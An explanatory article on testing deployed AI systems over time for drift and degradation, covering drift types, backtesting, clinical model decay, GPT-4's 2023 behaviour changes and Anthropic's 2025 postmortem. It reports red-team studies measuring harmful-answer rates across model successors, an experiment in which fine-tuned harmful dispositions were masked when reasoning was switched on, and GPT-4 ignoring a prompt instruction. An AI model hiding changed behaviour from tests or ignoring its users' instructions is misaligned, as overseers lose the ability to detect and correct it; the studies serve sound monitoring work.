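# How to test deployed AI systems over time for drift and degradation

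## What is drift, and why does one test before release not settle it?

Drift is a change over time in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's inputs, in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers, or in the system's own behaviour. Degradation is a fall over time in how well the system does its task. Developers usually test a system before release on cases whose correct answers they know. The score measures how one version of the system performed on those cases at that date. People then rely on the system for months or years while customers, rules, data feeds and software change.

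A score from before release can also mislead because the system may never have performed as well in service as it did in the laboratory. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that tests before release mostly run in controlled settings and miss much of what happens in real use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains that a diagnostic model can do worse when a hospital with different patients adopts it, and also within one hospital as the years pass. A tester who compares live results with a laboratory score will confuse a drop caused by the new setting with one that developed over time. The baseline, the measured performance against which later measurements are compared, should therefore come from the setting where the system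 is used.

### How a fixed model gets worse

A hypothetical insurer uses a system that sorts 1,000 claims a day into those to pay at once and those for staff to examine. At release, the system sorts 90% of claims correctly, and the insurer will accept no less than 85%. It takes 60 days to learn a claim's true outcome, which shows whether the system sorted it correctly. Staff also check 50 randomly chosen claims a day by hand.

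Write X for the contents of a claim, Y for the correct group, and f for the sorting rule stored in the model file. P(X) describes how often each kind of claim arrives. P(Y|X) describes how probable each answer is to be the correct one, given a claim of that kind. The accuracy of the system is then a weighted average over all kinds of claim x:

accuracy = sum over x of P(x) × P(Y = f(x) | x)

The model file fixes only f in this formula. The other two terms depend on the world, and accuracy can change when either of them does. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) describes a system that predicts the Earth's temperature from past places and dates alone. Its predictions go wrong over the years because the climate changes and its inputs don't record that change.

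**Input drift**, also called covariate shift or data drift, is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes a business that uses social and economic facts to make predictions about its customers while the mix of customers changes. The right answer for any given customer stays the same.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax law reform, after which the attributes that marked a compliant taxpayer no longer do. The change may affect only a small part of the input space. For example, when a new form of fraud appears, the correct label changes only for transactions that resemble it.

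**Label shift** is a change in P(Y), the overall share of each correct answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a disease model trained when the disease was rare and then used in an outbreak. Suppose a pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the pattern has a 47% chance of having it. If 20% have it, the chance is 67%. The pattern is still as common among the sick and among the healthy as it was before, but a model that still outputs 47% now understates the risk.

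Webb and colleagues note that label shift, a change in P(Y), cannot happen unless P(X) or P(Y|X) also changes. This is because P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|x) × P(x) over all inputs. In one of their examples, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. An improvement then halves the defect rate of one product. The overall defect rate falls to 7.5%, entirely because P(Y|X) changed.

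Researchers use these words loosely. Bayram and colleagues surveyed the vocabulary and found that the same kind of drift can have several names, and that one name can cover several kinds. For example, "concept shift" can mean a change in P(Y|X) or any sudden drift. Many authors use "concept drift" for every change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), and call a change in P(X) "virtual" and a change in P(Y|X) "real". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) still uses these terms, and notes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, meaning cases with known correct answers.

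### Changes in the system and in its users

In practice f does not stay fixed for long either. The model is part of a larger system of data pipelines, prompts (the standing instructions given to a language model), servers and applications. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists changes to any of these as causes of problems. An error in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that works correctly. At the insurer, for example, a garage network might start including tax in its repair estimates. The model would then receive a number a fifth higher for the same damage, even though the sorting rule had not changed.

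An update meant to improve a model can also make it worse. A model retrained on recent cases can lose what it had learned about older or rarer ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, which Guan and colleagues discuss. When a company rents its model from a provider, the update may also come without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) illustrates this with a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, the assistant occasionally ignores the instruction. No software error appears, satisfaction scores start to dip, and the problem goes on for weeks before anyone notices the pattern. The example is not a measured incident, but it shows why logs of errors and response times are a poor way to detect this kind of change.

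Users also change, partly in response to the system. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document what one of them called "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behaviour through using these systems. Predictions can also alter the data that arrive later. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of drift, called "performative". If claimants learn that short descriptions get paid faster, they will write short descriptions, and the insurer's system will have helped cause the drift in its own inputs.

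### Drift without degradation, and the reverse

Suppose the insurer receives 700 motor claims and 300 home claims a day, and the system sorts 90% of each kind correctly, or 900 in all (630 motor and 270 home). A stormy season then changes the mix to 400 motor and 600 home claims. The system still sorts 900 correctly (360 motor and 540 home). Any statistical comparison of the inputs will find a large change, even though accuracy is still 90%.

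That result depends on the system being equally accurate on both kinds of claim. If it instead sorts 93% of motor claims and 83% of home claims correctly, it still gets 900 right at release, but the same storm lowers its accuracy to 87%. A mix of 200 motor and 800 home claims would lower it to exactly 85%, the insurer's limit. In both cases, accuracy falls even though the correct answer for any given claim hasn't changed.

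A rule can also change while the mix stays at 700 and 300. The insurer's old rule was to pay all 80 daily water-leak claims at once, and the system sorted 72 of them correctly. New policy terms require staff to examine every one. The system still sorts them as before, so its 72 right answers become wrong and its 8 wrong answers become right. Correct sortings fall from 900 to 836 a day, an accuracy of 83.6%. The inputs and outputs look the same as last month because the system hasn't changed and is sorting the same mix of claims. If the insurer waited for true outcomes, the system would missort 64 extra claims a day for 60 days, or 3,840 claims, before the first evidence came in.

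*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in which a model's inputs shifted while its measured performance held. The study followed a chest X-ray classifier over 239,235 images taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the disease's arrival after some delay. Averaged over 14 conditions, the classifier's score for ranking images with a condition above images without it stayed roughly level. That average can hide changes in single conditions, whose scores moved more than the averages did in the study's simulated shifts.

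Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) took the separation further in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with an experiment whose effect they knew in advance. A classifier of chest X-rays computes its answer from a list of numbers, its internal representation of the image. The team altered this representation only in directions that the classifier's last step ignores, so the answers stayed the same. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six such trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. Both classifiers had fallen short of the quality standard the team set beforehand, so the study is evidence about monitors and not about clinical safety. It is still right to distinguish, as the study does, whether a change is detectable, whether it affects what the model uses, and whether it worsens a particular measure of performance, because each claim needs its own evidence.

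Teams watch inputs anyway, because the correct answers they need to measure performance arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners use input measures as a stand-in for performance even though these measures correlate only weakly with actual losses. Kore and colleagues sensibly propose treating an input alarm as a prompt to measure performance again. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system's answers are still right.

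### Four patterns in time

Drift also differs in how it unfolds, and this decides how easily a repeated test will catch it.

- **Sudden drift** replaces one state with another almost at once. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The insurer's new policy terms act in this way, and accuracy drops from 90% to 83.6% overnight.
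- **Gradual drift** has a transition. Old and new states may alternate until the new one prevails, as when engineers test a replacement sensor by switching between it and the faulty one; or one state may change smoothly into another, which many authors call incremental drift. If the insurer's accuracy falls by half a point a month, it reaches 85% after ten months, and no single month looks much worse than the one before. A comparison with the baseline shows the fall, whereas a comparison with last month may never do so.
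- **Recurring drift** brings back an earlier state, as with the different use of public transport on workdays and at weekends. A baseline that the insurer measured in June says little about January.
- **Temporary drift**, or a blip, is a short run of cases from a different state, after which the old one returns. Webb and colleagues give the sales of an online shop on Cyber Monday, the day of discounts after US Thanksgiving. They distinguish a blip from an outlier, which is a single odd case, and warn that a system that adapts to the blip may lose accuracy once it has passed.

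Authors disagree about whether seasonal changes count as drift. Webb and colleagues classify them as cyclical drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for changes that nobody could foresee, so it treats a hot summer as part of the concept. The dispute matters less to a tester than it seems, because a model can fail under predictable changes as well as surprising ones. When a change is seasonal, the tester can compare January with the previous January. The same paper notes that any list of drift types is only an empirical guideline, and real systems do combine them. For example, a slow change in the customer base can overlap with a yearly cycle and a software update.

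### What makes a test longitudinal

In a longitudinal test, a team measures the same quantity in a comparable way at planned times and bases a decision on the result. For the insurer, the quantity could be the share of hand-checked claims that the system sorted correctly. For the results to be comparable, staff must apply the same written rules in every wave (round of measurement). If stricter staff take over in May, accuracy will appear to fall even though the system sorts claims as it did in April. Planned times matter because a team that tests only after complaints will collect its data in bad weeks and learn little about ordinary ones.

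Deciding when to act requires a threshold agreed in advance. Guan and colleagues define degradation as a performance score that falls below the baseline score by more than a set margin. With a baseline of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the insurer acts when accuracy is below 85%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly defines a harmful shift as one that causes an excessive loss of performance. By that definition, the insurer's storm season is drift that calls for no repair, because accuracy is equal on both kinds of claim.

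Official usage is wider than this. Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system begins at least partial operation. They define monitoring as any measurement in that period, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit the term to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider economic and social trends. A single spot check would count as monitoring under this definition, but it would not be a longitudinal test.

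NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based the report on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants from companies, universities and testing organisations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Overall, the report describes best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring as "nascent". The obstacles it lists to checking that a system still works as intended include detecting drift and degradation, the lack of good data with known correct answers, and the burden of tracking performance over long periods. How often to measure is also an open question.

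These views come from people with an interest in the subject and were taken from notes. They do not measure how well organisations monitor their systems. A review by Naveed and colleagues is consistent with these views. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate it in live production. Most of the evidence they found on generative AI came from outside the academic literature and from vendors' own claims.

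## How much do predictive models degrade, and how quickly?

Predictive models, which classify cases or forecast numbers, degrade at different rates. In the studies below, some models stayed accurate for years without retraining, while others did well for a year and then failed abruptly. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who replayed timestamped records as if a model had been in use at the time. Fewer studies followed a model in actual use.

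### What the 91% figure measures

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports degradation in 91% of 128 pairings of a model type with a dataset. The study used four standard model types: ridge regression (a linear method), random forests and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and neural networks. The 32 datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, examination delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks.

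Every pair had to predict well at first, with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning the model accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. The team also chose data without abrupt changes in the outcome, to test whether models fail when nothing in the data would alarm a user.

For each pair they simulated 20,000 releases. A simulation picked a random release date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model a random number of days later. The measure was the error relative to that of the new model:

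relative error at age a = mean squared error at age a ÷ mean squared error at training time

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled. How much a doubling lowers R² depends on how accurate the model was at first. If the variance of the outcome hasn't changed, R² falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for the best models in the study and from 0.7 to 0.4 for the weakest.

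Vela and colleagues give no cut-off for how large a rise in error counted as degradation. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but they plot that measure for only two datasets. The 91% is therefore the share of pairs in which they saw a decline of any size.

The 91% figure comes from an experiment on 128 pairs of models and datasets, and it does not measure the share of deployed systems that fail. *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a blog post by the monitoring vendor Fiddler AI, presents it as a finding about machine-learning models in general. The experiment used only 32 datasets, each in four pairs, and 26 of them covered flights or share prices. All the models forecast numbers rather than sorting cases into classes, and none were retrained. An operator might also accept a larger error if the system still did its job. The experiment may understate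 the problem in less stable settings, though, because the team left out data with abrupt changes, which are an obvious cause of failure.

The pattern of decline is more useful to a tester than the percentage. Some models' errors hardly changed for several years, including those of a patient-traffic model whose data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. Other models' errors grew slowly. One neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same dataset. For another group of models, the typical error stayed low but the errors became more spread out, so an average would have hidden a growing number of bad predictions.

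Vela and colleagues' results support the claim that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another almost unharmed. They also conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not fully explain, but this goes further than their evidence. A frozen model gets worse only if something in the data changes. The team used a chart of the outcome over time to rule out abrupt changes, but such a chart can look steady while the relation between inputs and correct answers shifts.

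### A return to the mine after 34 months

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tested unchanged models on new recordings from the same site as the training data. The models locate a person underground, where satellite navigation does not work. Ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently at each place, and a neural network learns to recognise a place from a few seconds of smartphone readings of the field.

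The main site was a historic silver mine in Germany. Two people walked through it with three phones, past 49 markers about 25 metres apart. The model had to name the nearest marker and, for most markers, the walking direction, which made 95 possible answers. The team scored it on macro precision, which is how often the model was right when it gave a particular answer, averaged over all answers with equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.01.

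The team trained 112 model configurations three times each, with a different part of the data held out for testing:

| Data held out for testing | Median score | Typical overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random pieces of the same recordings | 0.992 | – |
| All recordings from one phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| All recordings by one person, on a phone also new to the model | 0.532 | 0.41 |

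The last column gives the median of the differences within matched configurations, so it does not equal the difference between the medians. The random split overstated performance because it put near copies of training windows in the test data. The network read the recordings in overlapping windows, and at the longest setting two neighbouring windows shared 699 of their 700 readings.

The pattern was the same in a second mine, which had formerly produced uranium. The best score fell from 0.999 with a random split to 0.826 with a new phone and 0.611 with a new person. Each person carried the same phones throughout, so the effects of changing the phone and changing the person overlap. The random split also favoured the wrong designs. In the uranium mine, adding the phone's tilt and heading to the most robust set of inputs raised the score by 0.01 with a random split but lowered it by 0.20 with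 a new phone.

None of this involved the passage of time: the gap between 0.992 and 0.532 existed on the first day.

After 34 months, the researchers went back with a phone that had not been on sale during the first campaign. The person carrying it was one whose recordings the models had not trained on. Only part of the mine was still accessible, so 42 of the 95 answers could occur. The physical markers had gone, and the team reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. For the best set of inputs, the score depended heavily on how they counted:

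| Test and way of counting | Score |
|---|---|
| Original test, new person and phone | 0.656 |
| Return visit, all 95 answers | 0.187 |
| Return visit, only the 42 answers that could occur | 0.422 |
| Return visit, 42 answers, neighbouring segment also counts as right | 0.636 |

Without adjustment, the score falls from 0.656 to 0.187, a loss of 47 points. Half of that loss, 23.5 points, occurs because 53 of the 95 answers can no longer occur and so score zero, which makes the average over all 95 only 42/95 of the average over the 42 that remain. Counting a neighbouring segment as correct, to allow for markers that the team put back in slightly the wrong place, removes another 21.4 points and leaves a loss of 2.1 points.

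Platte and colleagues claim only that at most 23 points of the loss come from real change in the magnetic patterns, and even those points may include the new phone's sensor noise. They rightly do not claim that the models degraded by only 2.1 points, because random guesses also gain from counting neighbours. The team estimates that guessing would produce about half of the benefit. The remaining score of 0.422 is still almost 18 times what guessing would achieve.

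Dropping the impossible answers from the score hides predictions of inaccessible places. One set of inputs scored 0.355 on the accessible places and another scored 0.340, but 41% of the predictions from the first set were inaccessible places, compared with 12% from the second. The team therefore reports this share next to every score from the return visit.

The result comes from two walks in one mine, with about 20 minutes of readings in total. Because the readings cover only two dates, they can't be used to tell whether performance dropped in the first month or declined gradually over three years. The study's method of breaking the decline into parts is more valuable than its measurement of the decline's size.

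### Clinical models over years

Medicine is the best-documented field because hospitals keep dated records with known outcomes. Guan and colleagues summarise a study by Young and Steele (2022), who used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals from 2016 to 2018. The models predicted at emergency admission whether a patient would die in hospital. Young and Steele followed their four best models for two and a half years and found that they could remain effective for more than a year after training, with a gradual decline.

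They also found that ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test before release, predicted long-term reliability poorly. It divides the cases at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model is therefore trained on some patients admitted after those it is tested on, which cannot happen in deployment.

Over longer periods, the losses can be severe. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, describes replicas of commercial systems from Dascena and Epic that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The worst replica fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade of records. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Only some of the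 replicas degraded, and they were trained on a public dataset, so the results show how this kind of model can degrade but do not measure the companies' own products in hospitals.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model also needs to be well calibrated, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Suppose a ward closely monitors everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and better treatment then halves every patient's true risk. The order of the patients is unchanged, but a patient with a predicted risk of 12% now has a true risk of 6%, so the ward is closely monitoring some patients whose true risk is below its 10% threshold.

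*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven regression and machine-learning methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days among patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Models built with all seven methods continued to rank patients well, but their calibration drifted. The kidney injury records covered nine years, and Guan and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in how often the injury occurred and in how the predictors related to it.

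*Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical systems after deployment, also reports that calibration worsened before ranking did, and by more. AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods while the calibration intercept and slope moved, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have had no warning. The intercept shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and the slope shows whether they are too extreme or too cautious.

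In the same study, missing inputs, late data and changes in which data fields were available were more strongly linked to worsening calibration than changes in the patients or in the frequency of the outcome. They also often appeared first. This association does not prove that the data problems caused the decline, but such problems are easy to record and can be detected without waiting for outcomes.

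Performance held, or nearly held, in other live tests. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that predicts death in hospital from data available at admission. Across 75,247 hospitalisations, its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, and the results on new patients were similar to those on past records from several hospitals. This shows that a model can keep its accuracy when it moves from old records to new patients, but not that the accuracy lasts for many years.

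*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery and ran inside a hospital's electronic records system. Its AUROC was lower than in the original study, and the drop was modest but statistically significant. However, the original data included outpatients, whereas the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery and are easy to rank as low-risk, so removing them could lower the AUROC even if the model performed as well as before on inpatients.

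A model can also appear to fail because its warnings help patients. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the record shows a high predicted risk and no death. The model's score therefore gets worse as doctors respond more effectively, and retraining on such records would train it to rate similar patients as low risk.

*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction studies, found few that tracked a model beyond 12 months. Among those that did, calibration commonly appeared to worsen over 12 to 36 months.

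### What decides the speed

Degradation depends most on how stable the setting is, including the data supply as well as the outside world. A hospital can have the same kinds of patients as last year and still feed a model late or incomplete records. In the mine, the phones, the people and the accessible tunnels changed, although the rock did not move.

Model type also matters, but there is no general ranking of types. In the example from Vela and colleagues, the simple linear model outlasted the neural network. In the Veterans Affairs study, the regression models needed updating more often than the machine-learning models. The first comparison used squared error and the second used calibration, and their data have little in common. A team has to compare candidate models on its own data.

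The third influence is the breadth of the training data. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks. Adding older data does not always help, because it may describe conditions that no longer exist. Training data can also be narrow in ways other than the period it covers. In the mine's hardest test, each model was trained on only one person's walks and then tested on another person's.

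A stricter test before release gives a more realistic estimate of a model's initial performance, but does not in itself slow its degradation. Platte and colleagues compared matched models after 34 months and found that those developed with a phone or person held out scored only about 0.004 higher than those developed with a random split. A difference in training settings could explain that gap.

### Backtesting before release

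A team can estimate the speed of decline before release by backtesting, which means training a model on older records and testing it on later ones. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* reports that 21 of 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health ignored time when they split their data into training and test sets. In that paper, Zhou, Chen and Lipton offer a framework for simulating how a model trained at each past date would have performed afterwards. The simulated releases of Vela and colleagues follow the same principle.

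The insurer from the earlier example could proceed as follows with three years of past claims.

1. Sort the claims by date, and keep for each one only the information that staff had on the day it arrived.
2. Choose a past release date and train the model on 12 months of claims whose true outcomes the insurer knew by then. Outcomes take 60 days, so the newest usable claim is about two months old at release.
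3. Freeze the model, its settings and its data preparation, and score it separately on each of the next 12 months.
4. Move the release date forward by a month and repeat, with the same amount of training data and equally large test sets. Three years of claims allow 11 release dates, at the ends of months 14 to 24, and therefore 132 monthly scores.
5. Group the scores by the age of the model. For each age, note the median and the lower quartile, the value that a quarter of the scores fall below.
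6. For each test month, also score a model trained on the latest claims available at that time.
7. Find the age at which the lower quartile drops below the 85% limit. Plan to retrain or replace the model before then.

When accuracy declines, the model may be failing to adapt, or the data may have become harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, describes this problem, and the sixth step addresses it. Suppose a model scores 90% when new and 86% six months later, in December. If a freshly trained model scores 87% in December, three of the four lost points reflect harder claims, and retraining would recover only one.

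The 11 release dates share most of their training and test months, so they provide much less evidence than 11 independent trials would. Old claims also don't include reactions to the new system, such as claimants learning to write short descriptions. And a backtest can reveal only the kinds of change that occurred during those three years. A backtest run before the insurer introduced the new policy terms on water leaks would not have predicted the overnight fall to 83.6%.

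## How do language-model services and agents change while in use?

A backtest needs a model that stays frozen while the test data move forward in time. A company that rents a language model can rarely arrange that, because the provider runs the model and can change it. If the insurer also rents a model to draft letters to claimants, the letters can come out differently in autumn than in spring even if its staff have changed nothing.

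### What can change behind one name

Customers usually reach a rented model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive outputs. Each request names a model. The name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version, or it may refer to one dated version, called a snapshot. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, warn that the vendor can change what it serves even under a fixed version name. The insurer should log the name with every request, but the log can't prove that the model stayed the same.

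The letters also depend on things that the model's name does not cover:

- The system prompt may change. If the provider or the insurer's own developers add an instruction to be brief, every letter gets shorter.
- Settings may change, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.
- The provider may move the model to other chips or serving software, and a fault there can corrupt the output of an unchanged model.
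- Tools and retrieved documents may change. If the model looks up policy terms in a database and someone replaces the files, the letters will differ.
- An agent, meaning a system that takes many steps towards a goal, may store notes from earlier cases and read them in later ones.

A setting can also hide a change that has already happened. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models on medical advice, raising the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers to questions about safe behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A customer who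 tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore encounter a problem that the test missed. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a provider's update has this effect.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

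All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, and ran their own test on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions needed to check.

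Researchers concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost capabilities. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability.

In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, as the critics had said.

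The March version's score is harder to explain as guesswork. If it again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84% overall. The two teams' results probably disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised many of the easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

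The biggest change was that the June version stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its responses averaged about four characters, enough for a bare yes or no, while the March version's averaged 638. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. This narrowed the gap between the versions from 33 points to 9, so most of the loss came from the June version ignoring the instruction.

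Random variation cannot explain changes of this size. On a second task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Kaplan points out that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, the answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

The dispute over computer code was similar. The June version of GPT-4 surrounded its code with extra text, and the test counted the answer as a failure because the code no longer ran as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The extra text would not matter to a person reading the answer, but it would break a program that runs the answer automatically. A customer should therefore test the service with the prompts and software it actually uses. If those stop working, the customer's system has degraded, even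 if a different prompt could restore the old performance.

GPT-4's June version did better on some tasks, such as questions that require combining several facts, so the study does not support the broad claim that GPT-4 got worse. The study also compared only two snapshots, which can't show how a service changes from week to week. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found mostly shifts of less than 5% on common benchmarks.

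### Repeated studies published in 2026

In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, Wiese (2026) gave the same 240 prompts to three services each week for ten weeks and collected 7,200 responses. He describes the services but does not name them. The prompts covered facts, reasoning, summaries, answers in a fixed format, code and safety. Three trained people scored correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which service had produced an answer.

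Model A, a closed commercial service, stayed stable. Model B, an openly available model on public servers, improved steadily. Model C, a commercial service that handles text and images, got worse between weeks 5 and 7. A statistical search for sudden changes placed the break in week 6, and the largest drop, in week 7, was 0.85 standard deviations. Stricter rating is an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered the scores of all three services. Noise between runs is also unlikely, because the variance of model C's scores across weeks was about 16 times the variance within a day.

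The evidence on safety is much weaker. An automatic filter flagged 1% of model C's safety answers as toxic at first, then 3%, then 1% again. With 40 safety prompts a week, a rise of two points is less than one answer. Wiese also states that his design can detect and date a change but cannot reveal its cause, because the providers publish no update logs.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, asked how safety changes when a provider replaces one model with the next. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, half of them text and half combining text with images. The team gave them to four models in a first wave and to the four successors in a second. People then rated how harmful each answer was, 82,256 ratings in all. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced harmful content:

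| Models | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Seventeen people rated the first wave and 12 rated the second. A general change in how strict the raters were could inflate or shrink all the differences, but it could not make two model families look worse and two look better. A bigger problem is that the paper's results section gives different first-wave rates from the appendix, which is the source of this table. With the results section's rates, Claude and GPT still get worse and Pixtral still improves, but Qwen no longer improves.

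Part of the rise for GPT and Claude may have occurred because the newer models refused outright less often, since raters put refusals in the least harmful category. A provider could thus do worse on this test by making a model more willing to answer. The comparison is also between different models rather than one model name over time, so it is most relevant to customers who must move to the successor when a provider retires the old version.

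*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to the experience of a customer who keeps the same service. It tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond in conversations that may feed a user's delusions. Results through the same API changed markedly between mid-August and early October. Results also differed dramatically between the API and the chat website, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model or very close. One possible reason is that OpenAI uses a router to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and testers cannot examine this routing at scale. A company whose staff use the website should not rely on tests run through the API.

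### What providers found in their own services

Outsiders can detect a change, but the provider holds the records that explain it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is unusually detailed. Users of its Claude models began to report worse answers in early August 2025. By late August the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation, which found three overlapping faults:

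| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters appeared in the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August – 2 September | No share given |
| The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From about 25 August; reversed 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No share given |

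The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It grew after 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more short requests to those servers. The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai words.

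The third fault was older and affected how the model chose each word. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and draws from the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed the fix because they believed they had solved the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

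Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These measures missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits relying on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

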